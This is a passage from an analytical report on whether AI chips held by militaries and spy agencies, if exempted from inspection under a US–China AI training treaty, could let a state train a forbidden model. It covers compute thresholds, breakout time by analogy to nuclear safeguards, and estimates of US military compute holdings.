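# Military compute excluded from inspection, and whether it could break an AI treaty

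## What a military exclusion is and what breakout means

Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but no government has signed one. The drafts mostly limit computing power ("compute"), because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips more easily than judge ideas or software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

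The simplest case is a treaty between two countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) invites readers to treat it as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance. Suppose these two countries agree to limit AI training. Inspectors enter commercial data centers, count the chips and check what they have been used for. But both countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI, and each government keeps some of their chips out of the inspectors' sight. These chips are excluded military compute, meaning AI chips held for defense or intelligence work that a treaty exempts from routine inspection. A negotiator needs to know whether these chips alone could train a model that the treaty forbids, and how many the treaty can exempt before the exemption becomes a way around it.

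Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to verify compliance. A data center keeps a record of what its chips did, inspectors test the record, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A military exclusion complicates this because it deliberately leaves the excluded chips' hours unexplained. The operator's argument then works only if those hours add up to less than a forbidden training run would take.

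Excluded compute differs from hidden compute. Other parties know that an exclusion exists, and the treaty may even state its size, whereas a secret data center is itself a violation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the older international nuclear safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. An exclusion probably also makes hidden data centers harder to find, since a government can explain a suspicious building by calling it military.

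### Why states would insist on one

The most obvious thing a military would want to keep secret about its chips is their location. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armed forces which regard their chips as a crucial part of their strength will not want a rival to know where all of them are. In a war, the rival could use a list of locations to choose targets. Short of war, the list would help someone planning a cyberattack.

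The amount of compute a state has can also reveal sensitive information. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a US–China agreement on declared training runs and finds that a monitor could learn how fast a state can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks lie, and which sites support national-security work. A count may also expose weakness, which a state that has been bluffing about its power would want to hide.

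In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish declarations of ownership (which data centers a party has) from declarations of use, which would cover models, code and data. They rate declarations of use as far more sensitive. This distinction is useful for a military exclusion because a government could disclose one total for its excluded chips and accept a cap on that total without revealing anything about its models.

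States have given up comparable secrets before. Baker points out that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker and colleagues use that precedent to play down the worry about targeting, and add that deterrence and physical shielding would reduce it further. The precedent seems strong for disclosing where chips are, but weaker for disclosing what they are used for. Knowing where a missile base is does not tell a rival how the missiles work, while an inspector with deep access to a chip could see the model on it.

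Some proposals therefore refuse a blanket exemption. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring. They propose lighter treatment for sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, but still insist on verifying that these sites do no dangerous AI work. They concede that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if parties see it as unfair. Harack and colleagues sketch another approach that combines strict monitoring hardware with concealment of its location. Schemes like these need equipment that nobody has yet built and tested against a hostile state, so a treaty signed soon would more likely exempt some military chips.

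Arms control agreements have made similar exclusions before. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection. Nuclear safeguards also have a gap for submarine fuel.

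### Laws that already leave defense out

Existing AI law treats a defense exemption as routine. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI statute, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved, according to the 2024 text quoted by the legal site Verfassungsblog. The grounds given in the preamble, in *Recital 24* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and the fact that defense policy is subject to public international law.

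The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on AI and human rights, excludes national defense entirely under Article 3(4). Article 3(2) also lets parties choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

These texts are weaker precedents than they look. The European Commission (2025) attributes the convention's exclusion of defense to the Council of Europe's Statute, so the drafters were staying within their organization's limits rather than bargaining over military AI. The EU's exemption also rests partly on how powers are divided between the EU and its member states. Two rivals negotiating a security treaty would face no such limits and could choose to include defense.

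The European texts show how not to draft the clause. They exempt by purpose, with no limit on size. A commercial firm's data center can qualify if the work in it is military, and Daley observes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. Verfassungsblog's contributor expects that even national security and public security will be hard to tell apart. That may be tolerable in a product safety law, but a treaty that limits training would need to exempt a stated quantity of chips. Otherwise, a government could widen the exemption by relabeling work as military.

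### Measuring a training run

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Pre-training builds a base model from large amounts of data, and post-training turns it into a capable system. Both consist of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale, so the size of a training run is measured by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

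Because chips differ in speed, computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. Scher and colleagues put that at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and rounding it to 10^15 introduces an error of about 1%. Two thousand chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as 1,000 H100e.

No training run reaches the rated speed. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and hardware fails and jobs restart. Utilization is the share of rated speed that a real run achieves. The worked examples use 35%, which is an assumption and not a measured figure for any military system. The whole calculation is then one line:

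**FLOP = chips (in H100e) × 10^15 × utilization × seconds**

Running 1,000 H100e for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) would produce 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 2.6 million, or roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just under the 10^24 FLOP above which Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training.

The same formula gives the time a run needs, which is the run's size divided by what the chips deliver each second. At 35% utilization, 1,000 H100e deliver 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 33 days. With 10,000 H100e, it would take a little over three days if the larger cluster were as efficient.

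The estimated time depends heavily on the assumed number format and utilization. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, while the formula above gives about 21. They assume 50% utilization instead of 35%, and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These two differences account for the gap, and they call their settings "realistic but optimistic". A government that wanted to violate the treaty would pick the faster settings if its engineers could manage them, so the formula may overstate how long a violator needs.

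### Breakout time and the significant quantity

The idea of breakout comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a much higher share. Centrifuges raise that share in stages and can make either reactor fuel or weapons material, so inspectors cannot take them as proof of a weapons program. They therefore ask how quickly the owner could switch from making fuel to making weapons material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines breakout time as the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a single weapon.

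The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has an official value for "enough" material, called a "significant quantity". This is the approximate amount for which the possibility that a state could make a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium. These figures are the amounts a state would have to divert, allowing for losses in processing, rather than the smallest mass that can explode.

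Breakout time is a quantity divided by a rate, as in the compute formula. Harack and colleagues remark that it also affects how far apart checks can be and still be politically acceptable. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh highly enriched uranium or plutonium within a month.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time. American officials estimated it at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year. The deal cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 and limited the enriched stockpile to 300 kilograms at low enrichment. Iran kept an enrichment program, but other governments gained time to detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran rebuilt its stockpile and capacity, and its estimated breakout time fell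 to weeks.

An AI treaty can use the same structure. A violating run, meaning a training run larger than the treaty allows or of a kind it forbids, replaces the significant quantity, and chips replace centrifuges. Breakout time is how long a party needs to complete a violation with a given stock of chips. It has to be longer than the response window, the time other parties need to detect the violation and act before the violator benefits from it. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for a graver event, an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. The narrower sense, completing a violation before others can respond, suits a cap on chips better because the size of a violating run can be calculated.

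Excluded chips shorten the response window because a forbidden training run on them is likely to be detected later. Inspectors might notice such a run in its first days at a monitored data center, but they can't see inside an excluded one. The first sign may instead come from a spy, a defector, or the finished model in use. Daley warns that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Without inspection, the main protection left is that the excluded chips are too few to finish a run quickly.

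### Where the nuclear comparison fails

An exemption for military chips resembles an exemption for centrifuges more than one for fuel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that chips are where the processing happens, while data is the material being processed. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a chip that finishes one training run can start another the next day. The 1,000 chips in the example produce 9 × 10^23 FLOP in a month and about 1.1 × 10^25 in a year, so a cap on the number of chips limits only how fast a government can compute. A government could also save a half-trained model to disk without losing progress. This would let it spread a forbidden run over many months, in the gaps between legitimate military jobs.

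The amount of compute that a violator needs also keeps falling. The IAEA's significant quantities have stood for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but AI training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a result that takes 1,000 chips 33 days now would take them 11 days next year and under four the year after.

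*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause between a leading and a following country, reaches a similar result by looking at hardware. It assumes that both sides comply and that compute keeps growing during the pause. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret with the leader's frozen position. After one year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. A response plan that was fast enough at signing can therefore be too slow two years later, even if both sides comply. The exact figures depend on how the model is calibrated, but the catch-up time shrinks because compute grows. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit can prevent violations indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to monitor the newest capabilities while governments prepare defenses.

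A trained model is also easier to duplicate than a nuclear weapon. Each uranium bomb needs its own supply of enriched uranium, but a model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which lets someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive training.

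Last, nobody knows the AI equivalent of 25 kilograms. Scher and colleagues say that no one can tell what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they set their limits low for that reason. Any figure in a treaty will be a negotiated guess, and a training run below it may still produce something the parties wanted to prevent. A limit on training compute would also miss some routes to new abilities. Daley points to reasoning models, which can gain some abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

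## Working out how much compute a violation needs

The number of chips needed for a violation depends mostly on how large a training run the treaty allows. Under the strictest published draft, a few hundred H100e could finish a forbidden run in three months. If a treaty forbids only runs larger than any company has yet attempted, a violation in the same time would take hundreds of thousands. A military exclusion of 10,000 H100e would therefore be a serious loophole in the first treaty but a fairly minor concern in the second.

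Negotiators could set a low ceiling on all training, freeze training at the size of today's largest runs, or set a high ceiling above which developers need a license. A draft treaty gives exact numbers for the low ceiling. The numbers for a freeze come from outsiders' estimates of the size of today's largest runs, and those estimates can be several times too high or too low.

### A low ceiling on all training

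The draft from Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, let the treaty's technical body see all the training code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty.

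They would prefer to limit what a model can do, and use compute only as a stand-in. They set the ban slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They expect models below the line to be safe with 2025 methods, and the gap leaves some room for methods to improve.

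Arms control has precedents for setting a limit below what companies already do. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each.

The threshold is 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not reach it by accident. Models of that size have seemed harmless so far. Inspecting the runs just above it would also help the technical body see whether training methods were improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research. The limit is 10^23 because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could limit how much they modified them.

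The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100e must be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. On the draft's optimistic settings, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP; at 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, they would need nearly six. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, a version of the text published alongside a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that 16 is twice the limit the book gave as clearly safe. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

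At these thresholds, even a small military exclusion could allow a violation. At 35% utilization, 370 H100e can complete a 10^24 run in 90 days. A military that skipped the reporting rules could breach the treaty with only four H100e, which can pass 10^22 in the same time. The thresholds could also fall. The head of the technical body may change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. If the ban threshold dropped to 3 × 10^23, 110 H100e would be enough to break it in 90 days.

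The draft lets the technical body authorize and oversee runs above the ban's threshold for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A defense ministry could apply for this exception, but it would then have to show the technical body the work it wanted to keep secret.

### A freeze at the current frontier

A freeze would forbid any training run larger than the largest one completed before the treaty. Companies could keep working at their present scale, so a freeze would probably win support more easily than a ban on models they already know how to build. But the treaty would have to state the limit as a number, and leading companies rarely publish the size of their runs.

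Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers fill the gaps. If they know a model's design and how much data it processed, they count the arithmetic. Each connection in the network costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, every time the model reads a token (a word or piece of a word). Training costs three times as much, because the computer must also work backward through the network to find out how to adjust it. That gives a rule of thumb:

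**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × connections used per token × tokens processed**

If they lack those details, they multiply chips by time and utilization, as in the worked examples here. They put utilization for large runs at roughly 30–50%, so 35% is toward the low end. If they don't know the hardware either, they can infer a run's size from the model's test scores. Epoch AI checked this method against models of known size and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^24. A treaty body that relied on test scores could therefore accuse a developer who stayed exactly at the draft's limit of using almost five times that much compute.

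The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. The researchers started from what they knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and made an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up since then. They warn that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant.

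Newer models have probably used more compute. *AI*, an October newsletter post (Parekh 2026), repeats a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forum writers estimate about 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, based on the size of data centers. They assume 200,000 H100s running for three months, but they are guessing how much of its hardware a company would devote to one model.

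Both figures suggest the largest runs are growing a little faster than some observers expected. Late in 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quoted Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who thought nobody would pre-train a model with 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He estimated such a run would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and he thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" for the company to tie up so many when it needed them to serve customers and run experiments. His forecast may still hold if the figure for GPT-6 Astra includes a large amount of post-training.

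The choice between these estimates matters a great deal for a military exclusion, because a 90-day run needs about 180,000 H100e if the freeze line is 5 × 10^26 and 480,000 if it is 1.3 × 10^27. Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way even for its most confident estimates. For Grok 4, that margin alone puts the requirement anywhere from about 60,000 to 550,000 H100e. These estimates are too uncertain for negotiators to responsibly set a cap, so a freeze would need companies to disclose the size of their largest runs and inspectors to check the records.

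The compute a violation needs also depends on the date of the freeze. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the trend continued through two years of negotiation, the largest run would grow 25-fold. A line now at 5 × 10^26 would move to about 1.25 × 10^28, and a 90-day run of that size would need around 4.6 million H100e.

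Delay therefore makes a frontier freeze harder to break with a fixed stock of military chips, but only because the permitted models would by then be much more powerful. Breaking the 10^24 ban would still take 370 chips whatever companies do in the meantime, while the world's supply of chips keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year.

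### A high ceiling with licensing

A third approach would require a license only for training above some high compute threshold. The EU AI Act already uses a compute threshold, though not to require licenses. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk" (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025), and their developers take on extra duties.

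More models exceed a fixed ceiling every year. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were above 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 was the first to cross 10^26, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Inspectors would soon face hundreds of license applications or pressure to raise the ceiling. Every increase would also raise the number of chips that a violation needs. A 90-day run takes 37,000 H100e at 10^26 FLOP and 370,000 at 10^27.

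A licensing rule and a military exclusion work badly together because a regulator has to learn what a developer plans to train, and how, before granting a license, while a defense ministry asks for an exclusion to keep that information secret. A classified run above the ceiling would either violate the treaty by going ahead without a license or go through a review by people the ministry does not trust. The only simple solution is to keep the excluded stock too small for a run above the ceiling, so that the ministry never has reason to apply for a license. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day run, that means staying well under 37,000 H100e.

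The ceiling also has to cover more than pre-training. Pre-training once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and its size was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Developers now spend much more on post-training and on generating artificial training data, so a rule that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of the compute. Scher and colleagues avoid this by defining a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task.

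### The chips needed for each rule

The table applies the run-size formula at 35% utilization. Entries are in H100e, rounded to two significant figures, and cover only the final training run, not the experiments that usually come before it.

| Size of run | 30 days | 90 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (draft treaty's limit on post-training) | 110 | 37 | 12 |
| 10^24 (draft treaty's ban on all training) | 1,100 | 370 | 120 |
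| 10^25 (EU AI Act threshold) | 11,000 | 3,700 | 1,200 |
| 10^26 (example of a licensing ceiling) | 110,000 | 37,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (estimate for Grok 4) | 550,000 | 180,000 | 61,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 (informal estimate for 2026 models) | 1,400,000 | 480,000 | 160,000 |

GPT-4's training run gives a rough check on the formula. Transformer cites leaked data showing that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so that is about 8,300 H100e. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula gives 7,700 H100e for that much compute over 90 days. The figures agree well, but Epoch AI also based its estimate on hardware and training time, so this mostly confirms that 35% is a sensible utilization for a run of that era.

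The table's chip counts look too high for more recent runs. Spread over 90 days, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours come to about 114,000 chips, compared with 180,000 in the table. That implies 56% utilization, which is above Epoch AI's usual range. Either estimate could be wrong, or xAI may have done some of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. The forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 explicitly assumes 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, so it comes to only 200,000 H100s, compared with 480,000 in the table.

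An 8-bit operation counts in full toward the draft treaty's limits, not as half, because Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A violator who used 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization would cross the 10^24 line in 90 days with about 130 H100s instead of 370. This is a reason to treat the table as the number of chips an ordinary team would need, and to assume that a skilled team could manage with roughly a third as many.

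The gap between the rules is just as wide in money and electricity. At the 2025 price of 16 H100s for $500,000, the 370 chips for a 10^24 run would cost about $12 million to buy, and the 180,000 chips for a 5 × 10^26 run would cost more than $5 billion. Renting chips for the 10^24 run would cost about $1.6 million at around $2 per H100-hour, the rate Epoch AI used for Grok 4. Epoch AI's assumptions about power imply roughly 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment. A 10^24 run would therefore draw about half a megawatt, as much as several hundred American homes, and a 5 × 10^26 run about 230 megawatts.

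A forbidden run under the draft treaty would thus be hidden by the normal activity of a modest military computing site. It would fit on 46 standard eight-chip servers in one room, so the treaty could not rely on a military's chips being scattered among many bases to prevent it. For a larger run, a government with 180,000 excluded chips at dozens of sites would need to connect them or move them together. Either step would take time, and other governments might notice. Transformer describes training across several data centers as less efficient than training in one.

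Commercial companies have already built single sites that could handle any run in the table, so the largest runs are out of reach only for an actor limited to a small stock of chips. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, which total about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly the amount used to train Grok 4. By November 2026 the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100e. At 35% utilization it could deliver about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

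### Longer runs and what limits them

Longer runs need fewer chips if utilization holds, as the table's columns show. Epoch AI reports that the time companies spend on their largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Training compute grew fivefold a year, so bigger and faster clusters must account for most of the rest of the growth.

Companies have an economic reason to limit the length of training runs. Chips and training methods improve quickly, so a developer who starts a very long run today may finish behind a competitor who waits a few months and does a shorter run with better tools. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the useful work that the budget buys grows at a steady exponential rate *g*. A run of length *L* that ends at the deadline then yields an amount of useful work proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch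 AI's central estimates are that methods improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together these give about 4.05-fold growth a year, so *g* is about 1.4 per year and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of about six to fourteen. It expects the largest runs to reach this limit around 2027.

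This limit would constrain a treaty violator much less. If the treaty's restrictions on research worked and training methods stopped improving, only the 1.35-fold gain in chips would remain, and the same formula gives a best length of more than three years. A government whose excluded stock is capped also could not freely replace old chips with newer ones. It would lose much of its remaining reason to wait, so it would start at once and keep going.

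Over three years, about 15,000 H100e would deliver 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run, and 3,000 would deliver 10^26. Only 30 would be enough to reach the draft treaty's 10^24 limit. The main deterrent to such a long run is fear of exposure, which grows with each extra month. A negotiator who assumes a 90-day run is therefore assuming that the violator is in a hurry. If other governments are unlikely to discover a run on excluded chips within a year, the relevant count for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run is about 45,000 H100e, a quarter of the 90-day figure.

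## Counting the compute that armed forces and intelligence agencies hold

No government publishes the number of AI chips its armed forces and spy agencies hold. Public records suggest that the American total in late 2026 is between about 50,000 and 150,000 H100e, and most of the lower figure comes from one machine at a nuclear-weapons laboratory. The Trump administration asked Congress in 2026 for enough money to add roughly a million more, but Congress had not approved it by the end of November. For China, public records allow only a guess.

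### How outsiders estimate a secret inventory

Counts usually start from a list of known machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 large AI systems, found through company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. The list covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, based on a comparison with estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers had made and sold. By 2025, governments and universities owned less than a fifth of the capacity on the list.

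Such lists probably miss military machines more often than commercial ones, because companies like to advertise their clusters and armies don't. Pilz and colleagues also left out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its day. In March 2025 that cut-off was about 2,000 H100e, so an army could have owned dozens of 1,000-chip clusters without appearing on the list. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, a list of known Nvidia clusters as of October 2026, has entries as small as 16 chips but none that belongs to an armed service or an intelligence agency.

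Subtracting the chips that companies are known to own from all the chips ever made would not give a reliable estimate of military compute either. Most of the remainder would be unannounced commercial chips, and an error in counting those could easily exceed any plausible military stock.

Budgets show what a military wants to buy, at least in countries that publish them in detail. They can overstate the stock because legislators may refuse the money, or understate it because agencies buy chips under other headings. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request has a procurement line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" that had no funding in 2025 or 2026. The department already owned clusters of AI chips by then, so it must have paid for them from other accounts. Intelligence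 budgets are mostly secret, and some machines are donated, including the most advanced AI computer known to be in military hands, a rack that Nvidia gave to the Naval Postgraduate School in California.

Contracts that name the hardware can be more exact than budgets, but contracts for classified work rarely become public. When reporters asked Amazon about its classified data centers in 2026, the company declined to comment. A contract may also pay for a service, such as a year of cloud access, without stating how many chips provide it.

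Electricity use offers a physical check on how much compute a site holds, since chips need power however they are classified. xAI's Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in early 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100e. Newer chips are more efficient. The Navy's rack needs about 135 kilowatts at peak and delivers roughly 180 H100e, which is 0.75 kilowatts each, or about 0.9 if cooling adds a fifth. A site that supplies 30 megawatts to AI chips could therefore hold 20,000 H100e of older chips or 33,000 of newer ones. On a military base, the larger error comes from estimating how much of the power goes to AI, because radars, workshops and housing use the same supply.

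Analysts can use satellite images of buildings, substations and cooling equipment to estimate a site's power and then its number of chips. This works well for a commercial campus in open country but badly for small clusters inside existing buildings. In *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, the Naval Postgraduate School describes its rack as running within the campus's existing power and water capacity, with cooling water pumped to the roof, none of which would look unusual from above.

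### Which computers to count

Chips that an army owns and keeps in its own buildings clearly count as military compute, but other organizations own much of the computing used for American defense work. The total can vary tenfold depending on what the definition includes.

The most important case is classified clouds, which are data centers that commercial firms run for secret government work. American intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a *New York Times* report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The buildings are physically separate from the company's ordinary data centers and follow stricter security rules. If a treaty counted only chips that governments own, these chips would not count toward the cap, even though inspectors could not see inside the buildings. Because the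 buildings are separate, a negotiator can count the whole facility as excluded compute instead of working out each agency's share of it.

The three main US nuclear-weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so their computers do not appear in the Pentagon's budget. The department also runs civilian science laboratories. One of these, Argonne in Illinois, plans two machines with a total of 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the State of AI Report's list. If those chips are as fast as the Navy's, the machines would amount to about 275,000 H100e. A clause that exempted "Department of Energy computers" would cover these research machines as well as the much smaller systems used for weapons work.

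Location is an equally poor guide to which compute is military. In November 2026 the US Army invited companies to lease land at nine installations, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, and build commercial data centers with their own power plants there (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). These data centers could serve any customer, yet a treaty that exempted everything on military bases would exempt them too. The House Appropriations Committee added language to its 2027 defense bill requiring scrutiny of data centers on military installations (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

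The most practical rule is to count every AI chip that inspectors may not visit, no matter who owns it or which department pays for it. A government then gains nothing by moving chips from one budget to another. It also has a reason to keep the exempt category small, because the chips in every building it closes to inspectors count against its cap.

### What the United States has installed

In its *Mandatory Budget Overview* of April 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) describes its clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, as "fragmented" and "disconnected". Separate offices bought the clusters as needs arose, and the document does not count them. The department has reason to emphasize the disorder because it is asking for money to replace this arrangement, but no public evidence points to a large central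 cluster that the document omits.

The Naval Postgraduate School has a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, which it describes as the first machine of its type in the US military, so the newest hardware seems to have arrived only recently. The school rates the rack at 360 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and gives no 16-bit figure. If it runs 16-bit numbers at half that speed, as an H100 does, it is equivalent to about 180 H100e. Its listed uses include weather research, war-gaming and training large models on operational data. Colossus 2 had 550,000 comparable chips in September 2026, according to Elon Musk.

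The weapons laboratories hold much more compute, which they use to simulate nuclear explosions because the United States no longer tests them. The State of AI Report lists 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips in Venado, a machine at Los Alamos. Each is roughly as fast as an H100. The list covers only Nvidia hardware, so it omits El Capitan, a classified system at Lawrence Livermore with about 44,000 AMD processors. By AMD's published ratings, each is slightly slower than an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the system totals about 43,000 H100e. El Capitan was designed for physics simulations and is busy running them, but a chip count has to include it because its processors can also train AI models.

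The Pentagon also runs shared supercomputing centers for engineers and weather forecasters. Traditional supercomputers do much of their work on ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to AI training, so their overall speed is a poor indicator of how many AI chips they contain.

The compute held by spy agencies is harder to count. The Inquirer reported in May 2026 that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on classified networks had too few Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. These chips need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, and the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build suitable facilities. The White House responded by approving a secret request for $9 billion and moving $800 million from other purposes to speed up purchases.

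The shortage was of only one generation of chips. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the NSA was using, could run on the previous generation, so the agencies evidently had some older hardware. A government might own tens of thousands of H100s and still be unable to run a model built for Grace Blackwell systems. It could train a model on those H100s, though less efficiently. The report therefore supports a fairly tight upper limit on the agencies' stock of the newest chips but gives little information about their older ones.

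A reasonable working range for the Pentagon's clusters and the classified clouds together is 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though this is a judgment because nobody outside government has measured it. The lower figure equals about 55 racks like the Navy's, which seems modest for a whole defense establishment and 18 intelligence agencies. The upper figure would have cost about $3.5 billion in hardware at early-2025 prices. Agencies could have spread that much across secret accounts, but spending on that scale fits poorly with the emergency purchase. At the prices worked out below, $800 million would buy about 20,000 H100e, and an emergency purchase of that size would be odd if the agencies already had several hundred thousand.

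The installed total is roughly 55,000 to 145,000 H100e, including about 45,000 at Los Alamos and Livermore. Leaving out these laboratories would cut the lower estimate by about four-fifths, so negotiators need to decide first whether to count them.

### What the administration asked for

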